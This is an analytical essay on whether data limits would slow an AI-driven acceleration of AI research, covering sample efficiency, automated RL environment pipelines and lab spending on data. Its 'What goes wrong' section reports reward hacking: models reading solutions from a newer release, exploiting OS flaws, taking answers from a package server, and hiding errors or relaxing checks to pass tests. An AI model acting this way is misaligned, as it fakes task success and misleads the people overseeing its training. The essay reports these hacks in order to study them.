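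This reply holds for progress from better algorithms, but not for progress from better data. Davidson expects data to become harder to improve, for two reasons.

One is what he calls the human-quality ceiling, the level of the best data that labs can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. A demonstration by a skilled undergraduate is below the ceiling, and one by a future superintelligence would be above it. Labs have so far improved their data by moving towards the ceiling. They filter out poor text, pay experienced professionals instead of casual workers, and build environments in which a model has to reproduce complex software that people wrote.

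Above the ceiling, AI has no better data to copy and has to make its own, for example by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training its successor to reach the same answer quickly. This uses scarce compute. Davidson does not think progress would stop there, because a problem is often easier to set and check than to solve. For example, human experts already build environments whose best solutions are better than anything they could produce themselves. He also notes that data in many areas has been close to the ceiling for some time. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the ceiling may matter little.

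His other reason is that models would lack training data on new techniques. They know the Transformer well because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it, but no such writing will exist when AI invents a replacement. The same applies to new programming languages and new ways of organising research, and these changes would also make old RL environments less relevant. AI might therefore match human researchers at using existing methods, then fall behind them once the work depends on methods it has invented. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax".

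AI could document each invention in the next model's training data. A few AI-written papers would probably not be enough, though, if that model learns as inefficiently as current models, which did not learn about the Transformer from the original paper alone. AI would need to produce thousands of varied examples of the new technique in use. A lab could avoid this work by sticking to familiar methods, but it would miss out on any benefits of the new ones.

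Davidson argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each would slow every step by about the same proportion. In Forethought's example, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make everything take 50% longer, the two periods become six months and a month and a half, but the second is still a quarter as long as the first.

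### How equal the handicap would be

In the Jones model, a handicap of this kind multiplies the rate of new improvements by a constant, here two thirds. It doesn't change λ, β or the weight of labour, so r stays the same. But if r is only slightly above 1, it could fall below 1 if the handicap is not quite constant.

The table shows how much room there is for data problems. It uses Forethought's middle estimates for the effect of labour and varies β to produce three values of r, the highest being the top of Forethought's range. The handicap is the factor by which data problems lengthen the time each software doubling takes.

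| r | Fall in time from one doubling to the next | Growth in the handicap per doubling that would cancel this | Doublings needed to recover from a one-time 50% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3% | 4% | 11.7 |
| 2.4 | 11% | 13% | 3.3 |
| 3.6 | 14% | 16% | 2.7 |

At an r of 1.2, progress would stop accelerating if the handicap grew by just 4% with each doubling of software. If the handicap appeared once and never grew, progress would still need nearly 12 doublings, or a more than 3,000-fold gain in efficiency, to return to its earlier pace. That is about as large as the whole gain in pretraining efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues traced from 2012 to 2023. Progress would still accelerate in a mathematical sense, but it might run into other limits before anyone noticed the acceleration.

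Davidson's example makes the handicap look less important because its second period is much shorter than its first. The pace would quadruple after about 40 doublings at an r of 1.2, and after 11 at an r of 2.4.

The handicap may well grow, for three reasons. The first technique that AI invents might replace only one part of the Transformer, and human writing would still explain the rest. After ten such replacements, little of that writing would apply, and each new technique would build on others that only AI had described. Grading may also get harder, because people find it harder to check work far better than their own than work that is only slightly better. And if each rise in quality takes more hours of machine thinking than the last, a fixed number of chips will produce fewer and fewer good examples.

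Other effects would shrink it. If a model learned as efficiently as a person, it could master a technique from a short write-up, so new techniques would become easier to learn as training improved. Davidson expects AI eventually to be better than people at learning new methods, because it could read everything about a method at once and practise it in thousands of parallel copies. Forethought also describes a case in which data gets steadily harder to improve until the ceiling and no harder after it. This growing difficulty would already have slowed past progress, so acceleration would be stronger than forecast once the difficulty stopped growing. Davidson considers this less likely than a sudden change at the ceiling.

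A reader commenting on the essay has a more basic objection. Good judgement about a fast-moving field requires learning quickly from a few examples, since nobody has many examples of the newest methods. The reader therefore doubts that progress can accelerate without more compute until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. If this is right, AI's inefficient learning would hold it back most at the start, when r has to be above 1 for acceleration to begin.

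The estimate of r compares how much software improved with how much research effort grew, so it may be too high if part of the improvement came from growth in something else. That could include data, such as the expert work that labs bought. Davidson makes this argument about compute, saying that if software would have improved half as fast without growth in training compute, r should be halved, which could easily prevent an explosion.

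The same reasoning applies to purchased data. If purchased human expertise produced one sixth of the measured gain in software and then stopped contributing, an r of 1.2 would fall to 1. Patel and Han attributed far more than a sixth of the gain in their experiment to better data, but the experiment did not include purchased expertise, whose share nobody has measured. If AI can do the experts' work, r need not fall, because AI labour would replace theirs.

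Davidson's equal-handicap argument therefore holds even if data gets harder to improve, as long as AI researchers can replace whatever people supplied. A commenter on an Epoch AI essay about software progress gives a reason to worry that they can't. The commenter expects labs to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom RL environments by the time AI research is automated, and doubts that automated researchers could sustain an explosion when it took so much effort to reach that point.

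Davidson says he would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement, not a calculation. The effect of a twofold slowdown also depends on when it comes. Late in an explosion, it would turn weeks into months. At his starting milestone, AI progress as a whole is only about twice as fast as before, so the slowdown would cancel the entire speedup. He expects new techniques to slow progress somewhat later, after AI has changed the field enough to make human writing about it outdated.

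### What a perfect learner could get from today's data

Sample efficiency is central to the dispute because a lab whose models learned from few examples would need little new data. Patel estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 100,000 to a million times as many. People also take in sights and sounds besides language, but Patel notes that deaf and blind people are just as intelligent without some of that input. He doubts that evolution explains the difference, since the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store anything like a trained model.

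Larger models are more sample-efficient, and a human brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a frontier model has weights. Scaling laws suggest that size alone will not close the gap. In the Chinchilla version:

prediction error = unavoidable error + error from limited model size + error from limited data

When a lab divides its compute well between model size and data, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove only the error from limited size. The lab could then let the error from limited data nearly double and still match its old results. Patel calculates that this would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about ten. Any larger reduction has to come from a different way of learning.

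Patel doubts that labs have made much progress on sample efficiency so far, and Davidson is also unsure how much it has improved in language models. Davidson still expects AI to reach human efficiency during an explosion. It could do so through better training algorithms, models that learn while they work, practice on synthetic data made from a few real examples, or an entirely new approach. The human brain shows that such efficiency is possible, but not how much research it would take to match it.

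The AI researcher Herbie Bradley thinks data limits are stronger than this. He suggested the distinction between quantity, quality and coverage to Davidson, and Reed credits him with an early version of the argument that AI needs wide use in the real world to become superintelligent. David Rein, another AI researcher, replied to Bradley with a thought experiment in which a perfect training algorithm runs on today's data.

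A lab that seems short of data may actually lack an algorithm that learns enough from the data it has. A graduate student becomes a good AI researcher after reading a tiny fraction of the papers and code that a lab already has and running a modest number of experiments. If a perfect algorithm could learn at least as much from each page as the student does, labs could get much more out of their existing data. AI research would then be limited by the algorithm, which automated researchers could work on, and collecting more data would be only one way to compensate for a poor algorithm.

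But even a perfect algorithm can't extract information that the data doesn't contain. DePue makes this point about undocumented procedures inside companies, and it applies to some of AI research too. No existing dataset shows whether an untried architecture will work at large scale. The graduate student learned partly from an adviser's comments and from failed experiments, and much of that was never written down.

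Bradley, quoted by Reed, objects to treating a lab as "a black box separate from the world" in which AI can improve without outside help. This objection has limited force for AI research, because the work happens in the lab itself. If a model's training runs keep failing, the lab can observe the failures, have its experts correct the model and build new tasks around the mistakes. It can also run experiments to produce missing results.

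Rein's thought experiment also leaves open who finds the perfect algorithm. The first automated researchers would themselves learn inefficiently. Patel asks whether such systems can overcome the remaining obstacles to humanlike learning, and no one has shown that they can. If they can't, better use of existing data will depend on human ideas for longer than Davidson expects.

### Whether learning methods transfer

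If AI researchers found a more efficient way to learn, they would have developed it mostly on digital tasks with quick, clear results, and it might work poorly on other tasks. Davidson replies that people confuse trained networks with learning algorithms. A network that AlphaZero trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games from their rules. Engineers designed the Transformer for language, and it later worked for images, audio and the control of robots. Evolution shaped human learning on the savannah, yet people use it to learn abstract mathematics.

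AlphaZero shows that an algorithm can transfer between games, but not that sample efficiency transfers. It mastered chess in four hours because chess, like Go, gives a program almost unlimited practice with perfectly reliable scores.

Self-driving cars lack those advantages. Transformer cites a comparison by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who argue that AI will spread gradually. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice, but they have taken decades to develop instead of hours, because safety and practical limits slow each round of learning. Even if a method transfers well to driving, the time needed to drive real miles may still slow progress.

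Yet the same example shows how much data a better algorithm could save. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 times as much data, even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier life count as training. If an AI could learn from only 20 hours of practice, the slowness of that practice would be a much smaller obstacle.

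AI research is more like Go than driving in some ways, because a failed training run harms nobody and a lab can start thousands of small runs at once. But nobody can simulate a large training run cheaply, so the equivalent of one game may cost millions of dollars. The history of self-driving cars is still weak evidence that AI would be slow to learn to do AI research. It is better evidence about hospitals, factories and other places where mistakes are dangerous and trials can't be sped up.

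Reed also questions how AI researchers would recognise a good learning algorithm. They would have to compare candidates on some set of problems, and a datacentre cut off from the world has only the problems that someone put there. Models might then improve on the tests without becoming more capable outside them. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark.

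As a partial safeguard, Davidson suggests that researchers could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, then test it on tasks that played no part in its development, such as an online game, specialised accounting software or an awkward government IT system. They would keep only what worked on these as well, and check it on a few tasks outside the datacentre. This would expose an algorithm that had merely adapted to coding, but might miss one that relied on many easy repetitions and instant scores if the new tasks allowed these too. The lab could also test the algorithm on its own research, which is a demanding real task. An algorithm that helped models learn to run better experiments would be useful to the feedback loop whether or not it helped with other jobs.

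Reed, DePue and Patel have their strongest case in the wider economy. Davidson guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, because efficient learners would need only a few months of recordings. He acknowledges that companies may refuse to share data that gives them an advantage, but expects AI labs to offer high prices or train a separate model for each company. Reed argues that some of the information can't be bought because it doesn't exist yet. No one knows what customers will want or how rivals will respond until they act, so AI would have to learn this by taking part in the market. Even if he is right, AI could become far better at AI research while most other work changed slowly.

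## Whether AI can build its own training environments

Automating all of AI research may require training environments for many kinds of work, which AI could supply if it could build them itself. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of the environment-building jobs that staff gave them. By then, however, several Chinese labs had described pipelines in which agents make coding environments almost from start to finish. The results probably differ partly because a pipeline repeats one procedure thousands of times, whereas OpenAI's staff may have asked for new kinds of environments.

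### Making one coding environment

Two of the fullest recent accounts are *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on its language models. A lab might, for example, want a task in which a model adds a feature to an open-source program.

The lab first needs a suitable repository. At DeepSeek, an agent checks whether the repository's program runs inside a container (an isolated set-up with its own files and software) and whether tests could verify changes to the program. People set the selection rules, such as a minimum number of stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

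An agent then picks a saved version of the code, installs the software it depends on and stores the result, so that every attempt starts from the same point. The builders also have to remove anything that gives away the answer. Xiaomi deletes later versions of the code, leftover patches and build logs, and blocks access to online copies.

Next, the task needs a description. If the program's developers later added the feature themselves, a user's original request may describe it well enough. Otherwise a model writes the description from the developers' change and is told to leave out how they implemented it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that some tasks ran correctly but were so vague that an agent would struggle to solve them in the way the grader expected. Beam's developers rewrote the descriptions where they could and dropped the remaining faulty tasks.

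The grader is usually a set of tests. Some must fail at the start and pass once the feature works, while others must pass before and after the change, to show that nothing else broke. Pipelines reuse the developers' tests where these exist, and agents write the rest.

The developers' own change can serve as the reference solution. Xiaomi runs the tests eight times with the change and eight times without it, and keeps the task only if each version gives the same results every time. If an agent invented the feature, there is no developers' change to use, so an agent has to write the solution too. The same misunderstanding can then end up in both the solution and the tests.

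Agents now attempt the task, which shows how hard it is and exposes faulty tests. At Xiaomi, one agent makes four attempts, and a second reads them all and decides which are correct. The tests probably miss something if the second agent rejects a solution that passed them, and they are probably too strict if it accepts one that failed.

Another agent attacks the grader by trying to earn the reward without doing the work. Finally, the lab discards or revises the task. DeepSeek has a repair agent that corrects faults, adjusts requirements that are too easy or too hard, and sends the task back through the checks. The company also keeps auditing tasks already in use, because each training run produces new attempts that may reveal a fault.

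Agents therefore take part in every step of making a coding environment, but people wrote most of the underlying software and supply much of what makes the environments realistic. DeepSeek and Xiaomi both build on requests or coding sessions from their own employees, and Xiaomi also licenses tasks from vendors. DeepSeek calls its model's ability to construct tasks "far from perfect" and now trains the model to improve by rewarding it for tasks that are difficult and free of serious flaws.

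### Setting the difficulty

Common RL methods compare a model's attempts at the same task with each other, so the model learns nothing from tasks it always passes or always fails. In the simplest version, each attempt's learning signal is its score minus the average score of all the attempts, so every signal is zero if they all pass or all fail.

Xiaomi makes 16 attempts at each task in a training step and discards groups with identical results. For a task with success rate p, the chance that a group of 16 contains both a success and a failure is:

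chance of a useful group = 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

| Success rate | Chance that a group of 16 is useful |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 128 | 12% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 3% | 39% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 70% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 15% |
| 100% | 0% |

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks to have a success rate of at least 2–3%, at which about a third of the groups give a signal. One interviewee would drop a task at a 70% success rate, even though almost every group still gives a signal at that rate. The reason must be that the model learns more from harder tasks.

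A lab may still want some tasks that its model cannot yet solve, because the model may learn to solve them later in the training run. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. But a success rate of 0% may also mean that the task is impossible. An expert can check this by trying to solve the task without seeing the answer, so people are still useful for checking tasks that the model cannot solve.

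AI can do much of the remaining calibration. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a method for choosing whether to make an existing task harder, easier or just different, so that the new task is near the limit of what the current model can do. The easier versions help the model work up to tasks it can't yet do. This process mainly requires compute, because measuring a success rate takes many attempts.

### What the pipelines have produced

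Early pipelines built training tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a project. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes one pipeline, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. The yield was under 5% because most pull requests lacked a clear description, suitable tests or some other requirement.

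*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reversed the procedure by starting with a working copy of each repository and breaking it. A language model inserted a bug, rewrote a function from its description or undid a real improvement. A simple program also made random changes, such as deleting a loop, and combined several bugs into one task. Yang and colleagues kept only the bugs that made at least one previously passing test fail, which half of the candidates did. The original code served as the solution.

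The method produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's labour. The researcher spent most of those hours checking the installation instructions, at about seven minutes per repository. To test the tasks, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt some of them and trained a smaller model on 5,016 successful attempts. The smaller model's score on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. Some of this gain came from imitating a stronger model, so it does not show how much a model would improve by learning from its own attempts at the tasks.

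*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) extended the approach beyond code. In one example, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and the limit on other spending depends on the price of the second night's hotel. An agent collected the travel data, built tools to search it, and wrote a simple task with a solution and a program to check answers. Like the model, the solution could get the data only through the tools. The agent then made the task harder in stages, updating the solution and checker each time. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. It used these alongside 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

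The numbers of tasks and environments grew quickly in 2026. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes 100,000 verified tasks from 5,200 repositories. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), the pipeline behind those tasks uses one agent to build the environment, one to write the tests and one to describe the problem. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Alibaba, reports a total of about 800,000 tasks. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 environments based on real software issues in nine programming languages.

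The overview *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* cites two projects in which adding environments helped a lot at first and then much less. Artificial bugs may also differ from the mistakes programmers make. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by reversing real bug fixes and training a model to introduce the original kinds of error. Judges comparing bugs considered those from its two versions more likely to occur in real development 56% and 61% of the time, only modestly better than chance.

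Models trained on such tasks have improved considerably. During reinforcement learning, the larger of Xiaomi's two models rose from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. DeepSeek used standard training methods for V4.1-Flash and credits essentially all the gains from its final stages of training to better synthesised data and environments. These results suggest that AI-built environments are at least somewhat useful. But both companies mixed agents' work with material from employees and other people, and neither reports what the agents' work would have achieved alone.

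Some researchers have also connected the steps into a loop. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes a project called Agent-World. After each round of training, an agent looks for the environments where the model did worst, and other software then generates new tasks aimed at those weaknesses. The model improved over successive rounds, though this does not show how long such a loop can continue.

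### Environments for AI research

For automated AI research, the most relevant environments are those in which a model has to improve another model. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) built such environments without human supervision. They had GPT-5 propose 1,000 research topics and, for most of them, find a real dataset. GPT-5 then wrote a basic solution for the agent to improve and a program to score the results. It also tried each task itself, and if an error occurred, it repaired the code or started again.

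Of the 1,000 topics, 86 had no suitable dataset and 359 never produced a working environment, which left 555 tasks. Cai and colleagues trained small models on GPT-5's better attempts at these tasks. The models' combined scores on MLGym, a set of machine-learning research tasks, rose by between 5.7% and 9.1%, only somewhat more than the variation between repeated tests. Gains were larger on another benchmark. Training on attempts by a weaker open model with 32 billion weights also improved models with 8 and 14 billion.

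The check for a working environment required only that the task run from beginning to end and return a number, not that the number measure good research. These environments also teach a model to improve a given starting point on a given dataset, which is closer to engineering than to choosing a research question. Greenblatt and Patel disputed the value of small tasks like these for large projects.

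*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a way to generate more such tasks. One agent reduces an existing task to its mathematical structure, such as the type of data and the number of categories, and other agents give that structure a new subject, new data and a new grader. The environments are lightweight so that each attempt needs less compute for experiments, but a model cannot learn from them which ideas work only at large scale.

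Building environments is a form of AI research, because someone has to work out what a model does badly and which practice would help. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this. Four agents, running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, tried to improve a fixed open model on each of six benchmarks. The agents could choose the training data and a few settings, but not the rest of the training method. Each had a nominal 16 hours and $500 for training.

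The agents improved on their first valid attempt in 14 of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. In 23 of the 24, the best attempt came before the last one, and 18 of these searches ended with a lower score. A lab can keep the best version and discard the rest, so these declines matter less, but they still suggest that agents did not reliably learn from their results. They misjudged what the model was missing or wrote examples that did not match the skill it needed. The agents were choosing examples for the model to imitate, so the test does not show how well they would design graders for RL.

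### What goes wrong

Reward hacking is the best-documented problem. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a model that had to fix a bug in pytest, a tool for testing programs, and instead installed a newer release and read the solution there. Xiaomi used an agent to search its training environments for such hacks. The agent started with known tricks and found many that nobody had noticed. It kept finding more after each round of repairs, until it could no longer break any environment. Confirmed hacks then stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training.

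That figure leaves out any hacks that the graders missed. An attacking agent can also fall behind the model being trained, so Xiaomi kept auditing attempts. DeepSeek's agents exploited recently disclosed flaws in the operating system and took answers from a server that distributes software packages. A better model therefore helps to build and attack environments, but it also needs environments that are harder to exploit.

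Copies of websites and office programs often don't work. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that builders commonly have AI produce "a buggy website which isn't useful". A button that does nothing can make a task impossible, and an unrealistic one may teach the model habits that fail on the real site.

Newer pipelines have made progress. *SoftwareGym* (2026) describes agents that design desktop applications, test them and repair what fails. On average, 91.5% of the interface tasks used to check its 182 applications worked. Training on attempts collected in these applications raised a model's score on OSWorld, a test of real computer use, from 41% to 57%, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. None of the training data came from OSWorld's own applications, so the generated ones were evidently good enough to teach skills that carried over.

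Graders can also miss differences in quality, since two programs may pass the same tests even though one is far easier to maintain. In *Sweatshop data is over* (2025), Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, argue that coding tools fall short of professional standards because their training mainly rewarded code that passes simple tests.

Xiaomi saw this happen during training. Models that learned from test results alone increasingly hid errors, relaxed checks and added code for cases that might never arise, all of which made passing more likely. The company had a grading agent compare all the attempts at a task and move some of the reward from clumsy successes to cleaner ones. Models then tended to write smaller, more precise patches, and their pass rate kept improving for longer. In the main run of the larger model, grading took 12.7% of the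 compute. Extra compute can therefore improve a grader, at least where an agent can recognise good work.

Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, thinks AI agents often can't build their own training environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he argues that a model can't reliably define success on tasks beyond its own ability. For example, if a lab wants to improve Anthropic's Fable, a grading guide written by Fable might be only half right, which is too unreliable for training. Foody would let models fill an environment with documents and messages, but have experts write the tasks and the grading criteria. He makes exceptions for some code, for cybersecurity, and for weaker models that learn from a stronger one.

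### Why a model can set tasks it cannot solve

Forethought replies that difficult problems are often easier to construct and check than to solve, which fits the exceptions well. Deleting a loop from a large program takes no skill, but working out what is missing may take a lot. Similarly, a short program can check whether a travel plan meets many constraints, though finding such a plan would take a long search.

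GPT-5 built 555 research tasks for Cai and colleagues. On 195 of them, it never beat its own starting solution in up to 256 attempts per task, and on 72 of those 195 it did not produce even a valid answer. A model can therefore produce tasks that it fails, but it cannot easily tell a hard task from an impossible or badly written one.

DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps only tasks with at least one success in 100 attempts, which avoids this problem but also removes every task the model cannot yet solve. A pipeline that breaks working code does not need such a rule, because the original code proves that a solution exists. The difficulty of its tasks then depends more on the software people have already written than on the model that builds the environment.

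The reply is weaker for work that no program can check. A model can generate a legal dispute and the task of writing a memo about it, but grading the memo requires knowing what a good one contains. AI research includes both kinds of work. An experiment can show whether a new training method is faster, but there is no similarly quick test for a choice of research direction. Making a familiar task harder may also give a model more practice at the same skill without teaching it a new one.

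### Experts and quality control

People who build environments mostly report that good human work is scarce, but they disagree about which part of it is scarce. A founder told Barber and Denain that the main obstacle to growth is managing experts and checking their work, and that experts are not especially hard to find. Another interviewee worried that contractors paid for their expertise might secretly use a language model to do the work.

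Peter McIntyre, chief executive of Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that experts are the bottleneck. The company builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Designing good attacks takes specialists, and the supply of top specialists is limited. McIntyre thinks this could change eventually, but warns that builders who go too fast will "just produce slop".

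Foody says Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to roughly 5,000 people working full time, and that growth was accelerating. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that people still wrote most grading guides, though they expected models to become more reliable at writing them.

These builders all have a reason to emphasise human expertise, because they sell it or products that depend on it. But some pipelines that rely heavily on AI also start from human judgement. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which covers work in the semiconductor industry, describes agents that generate environments from real scenarios that experts have reviewed. *SETA* (2026) bases tasks for command-line agents on data that people have validated. One expert's scenario can lead to many tasks, so expert hours per task may fall even while labs hire more experts in total.

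### Whether better environments would cause a sudden jump

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues against expecting a sudden leap when a lab gets good RL environments, even if poor ones have held RL back. Labs had already been improving their environments, which partly explained the existing rate of progress, so further improvements would be needed just to maintain it. A lab that moved more staff to building environments would also take them away from other projects that were probably almost as valuable.

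In an essay, Redwood Research applies similar reasoning to environments built by AI. It argues that models will help people build mediocre environments before they can build excellent ones alone, so the benefits should arrive gradually. Redwood accepts that models improving their own training data could eventually make progress accelerate, but sees no reason to expect this to begin suddenly at some threshold.

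Redwood Research roughly guessed that models would need to complete 24-hour tasks 80% of the time to build good new kinds of environment mostly by themselves, and that they might reach this level by 2028. METR's figure for public models in November 2026 was up to 27 hours, but at a success rate of only 50%, so those models may not have reached that level.

Events since then have been mostly consistent with gradual change. Agents took over more steps of building environments between SWE-smith and the pipelines of late 2026, while Mercor's experts worked more hours. However, METR's public findings do not show how much of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace came from better environments. The argument for a smooth trend therefore gives more reason to doubt a sudden jump than to doubt faster progress over a year or two.

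### How to measure automation

The simplest measure is human hours per accepted task. The hours should include the time of experts, reviewers and the engineers who run the pipeline, and the total is divided by the number of tasks that pass the final checks. SWE-smith took 20 hours of human work for 50,137 tasks, or about 1.4 seconds each. Foody gives the example of a task that takes an expert ten hours, which is about 25,000 times as long. But this compares small bugs with difficult professional work, and the SWE-smith figure leaves out the years that programmers spent writing the repositories and their tests. Xiaomi and DeepSeek do not report how many human hours their latest pipelines required.

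Another measure is the share of proposed tasks that a lab accepts without human edits. Public figures come close to this, but they count what passed an automatic filter, which is an easier standard. Half of SWE-smith's candidate bugs broke a test, and 555 of Cai and colleagues' 1,000 topics became working environments. In a project called Endless Terminals, about half of the tasks that survived the building stage were solvable, according to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*. A lab could raise the share by weakening the filter, so the measure means little unless experts inspect a sample and apply the same standard each time. OpenAI's 29% is closer to what a lab's staff would accept, but it covers whole jobs rather than individual tasks.

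The most informative measure is how much a model gains from a synthetic task compared with a human-made one:

relative value = gain from n synthetic tasks / gain from n human-made tasks

A fair comparison of the two gains would use the same model and training method, and a test that neither set of tasks resembles too closely. Yang and colleagues came closest to this. They trained a small model on equal numbers of successful attempts at different kinds of task. It solved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on tasks that undid real improvements, 8.8% after training on functions that a model had rewritten, and 8.6% after training on random changes made by a program. The differences between these three results are well within the margins of error. It solved only 5.7% after training on tasks in which a model had deliberately inserted a bug. In a separate test, it solved 7.7% after training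 with task descriptions written by a model, about the same as the 7.8% it solved after training with the originals.

Synthetic coding tasks were therefore almost as useful as those based on real code changes, at least for a weak model in 2025 that learned by imitation. Frontier labs have not published a comparable figure for RL. For professional work, Foody reports that training an open model on 1,800 tasks from Mercor raised its corporate law score from 4.7% to 26.6%, but gives no result for the same number of tasks written by AI.

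## How outsiders estimate what labs spend on data

Labs disclose much less about their spending on data than on compute. When Cunningham and colleagues listed the numbers needed to judge whether AI progress could sustain itself, they found almost no estimates of data spending. They suggest that labs publish what they spend on data, or that outsiders piece together part of it from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

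A few rough totals exist. Investors and industry insiders cited in *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), a Verge article on the companies that sell training data, guessed that labs would spend more than $10 billion in 2025 and that about five companies would account for most of it. In July 2026, DePue put spending across all data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year. *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market*, by the market-research firm Slator, gives about $9.3 billion for 2026.

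These totals cover different things. DePue and Slator both count only payments to outside suppliers, but Slator includes buyers who adapt or deploy models that other companies built. The scope of the $10 billion guess is unclear. DePue's figure is lower, even though it is for a later date and data companies grew rapidly in between, so the guess may include some in-house work or be too high.

Outsiders can check such totals against leaked budgets, suppliers' revenues, task prices, company filings and job advertisements, each of which covers a different part of the spending.

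### Leaked budgets

A leaked budget can be the most direct evidence, since it comes from the lab and may list data separately. In 2024, OpenAI expected its spending on training data to fall from $500 million to $200 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*.

OpenAI made this forecast before labs began buying RL environments in bulk, and it was probably wrong. Data companies that sell to OpenAI have since multiplied their revenue. According to an unconfirmed report, OpenAI projected in 2025 that its data costs would instead rise to several billion dollars a year by 2030.

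The best-known figure for Anthropic is also for planned spending. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Anthropic may have spent more or less. The figure covers only environments, not expert demonstrations, ratings of models' answers or licensed text.

AI labs revise their plans often and by large amounts. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Says Its Business Will Burn $115 Billion Through 2029* that OpenAI had raised its cash burn forecast to that figure. Fortune (2025) put the increase at about $80 billion, which means the forecast more than tripled. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* describes another large revision, for the period to 2030.

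News outlets can also change what a figure covers when they repeat it. Fortune reports that OpenAI expected to spend $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030, while The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* gives the same number for inference alone. A leaked figure for "data" could cause the same confusion, because it might or might not include licences, environments and the wages of in-house experts.

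### What data companies earn

Data companies often reveal their revenue when seeking investors, so these figures are more recent and plentiful than leaked budgets. The table gives annualised revenue, which is revenue over a short period scaled up to a full year.

| Company | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $100 million (February 2025) | $2 billion (June 2026) |
| Handshake (AI training only) | $50 million (May 2025) | Over $1 billion (2026) |
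| Micro1 | $100 million (eight months earlier) | $500 million (second half of 2026) |
| Snorkel AI | About $20 million (September 2025) | Over $350 million (September 2026) |

The two oldest figures come from Asplund, in *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*. Mercor's latest figure comes from financial documents obtained by The Information and summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, put its AI revenue at nearly $1 billion, and Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that it passed $1 billion in 2026. Inc. Russia is also the source for Micro1. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* gives the figures for Snorkel, which used to sell software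 and now sells finished datasets and environments.

Together the four companies bring in about $3.9 billion a year, a little over half of DePue's $7 billion. The rest would have to come from Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and many smaller suppliers. That is plausible, since Scale and Surge were major suppliers before most of the companies in the table grew rapidly. Supplier revenues therefore support a total of several billion dollars a year in 2026, but not a precise figure.

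The suppliers' revenues give less support to the guess that labs spent more than $10 billion in 2025. Mercor's revenue for all of 2025 was below the $614 million it earned in the first half of 2026, and the other three suppliers were also much smaller in 2025. Most of the $10 billion would have had to go to other suppliers, owners of copyrighted text or the labs' own staff.

### From a supplier's revenue to a lab's spending

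Most of these companies hire experts as contractors and bill labs for their work. Gross revenue is the whole bill, while net revenue is what the company keeps after paying the contractors. Micro1's $500 million is gross, and its net revenue is $150–200 million. Labs pay the whole bill, so gross revenue is the right measure of their spending. Adding one company's gross revenue to another's net revenue would understate that spending.

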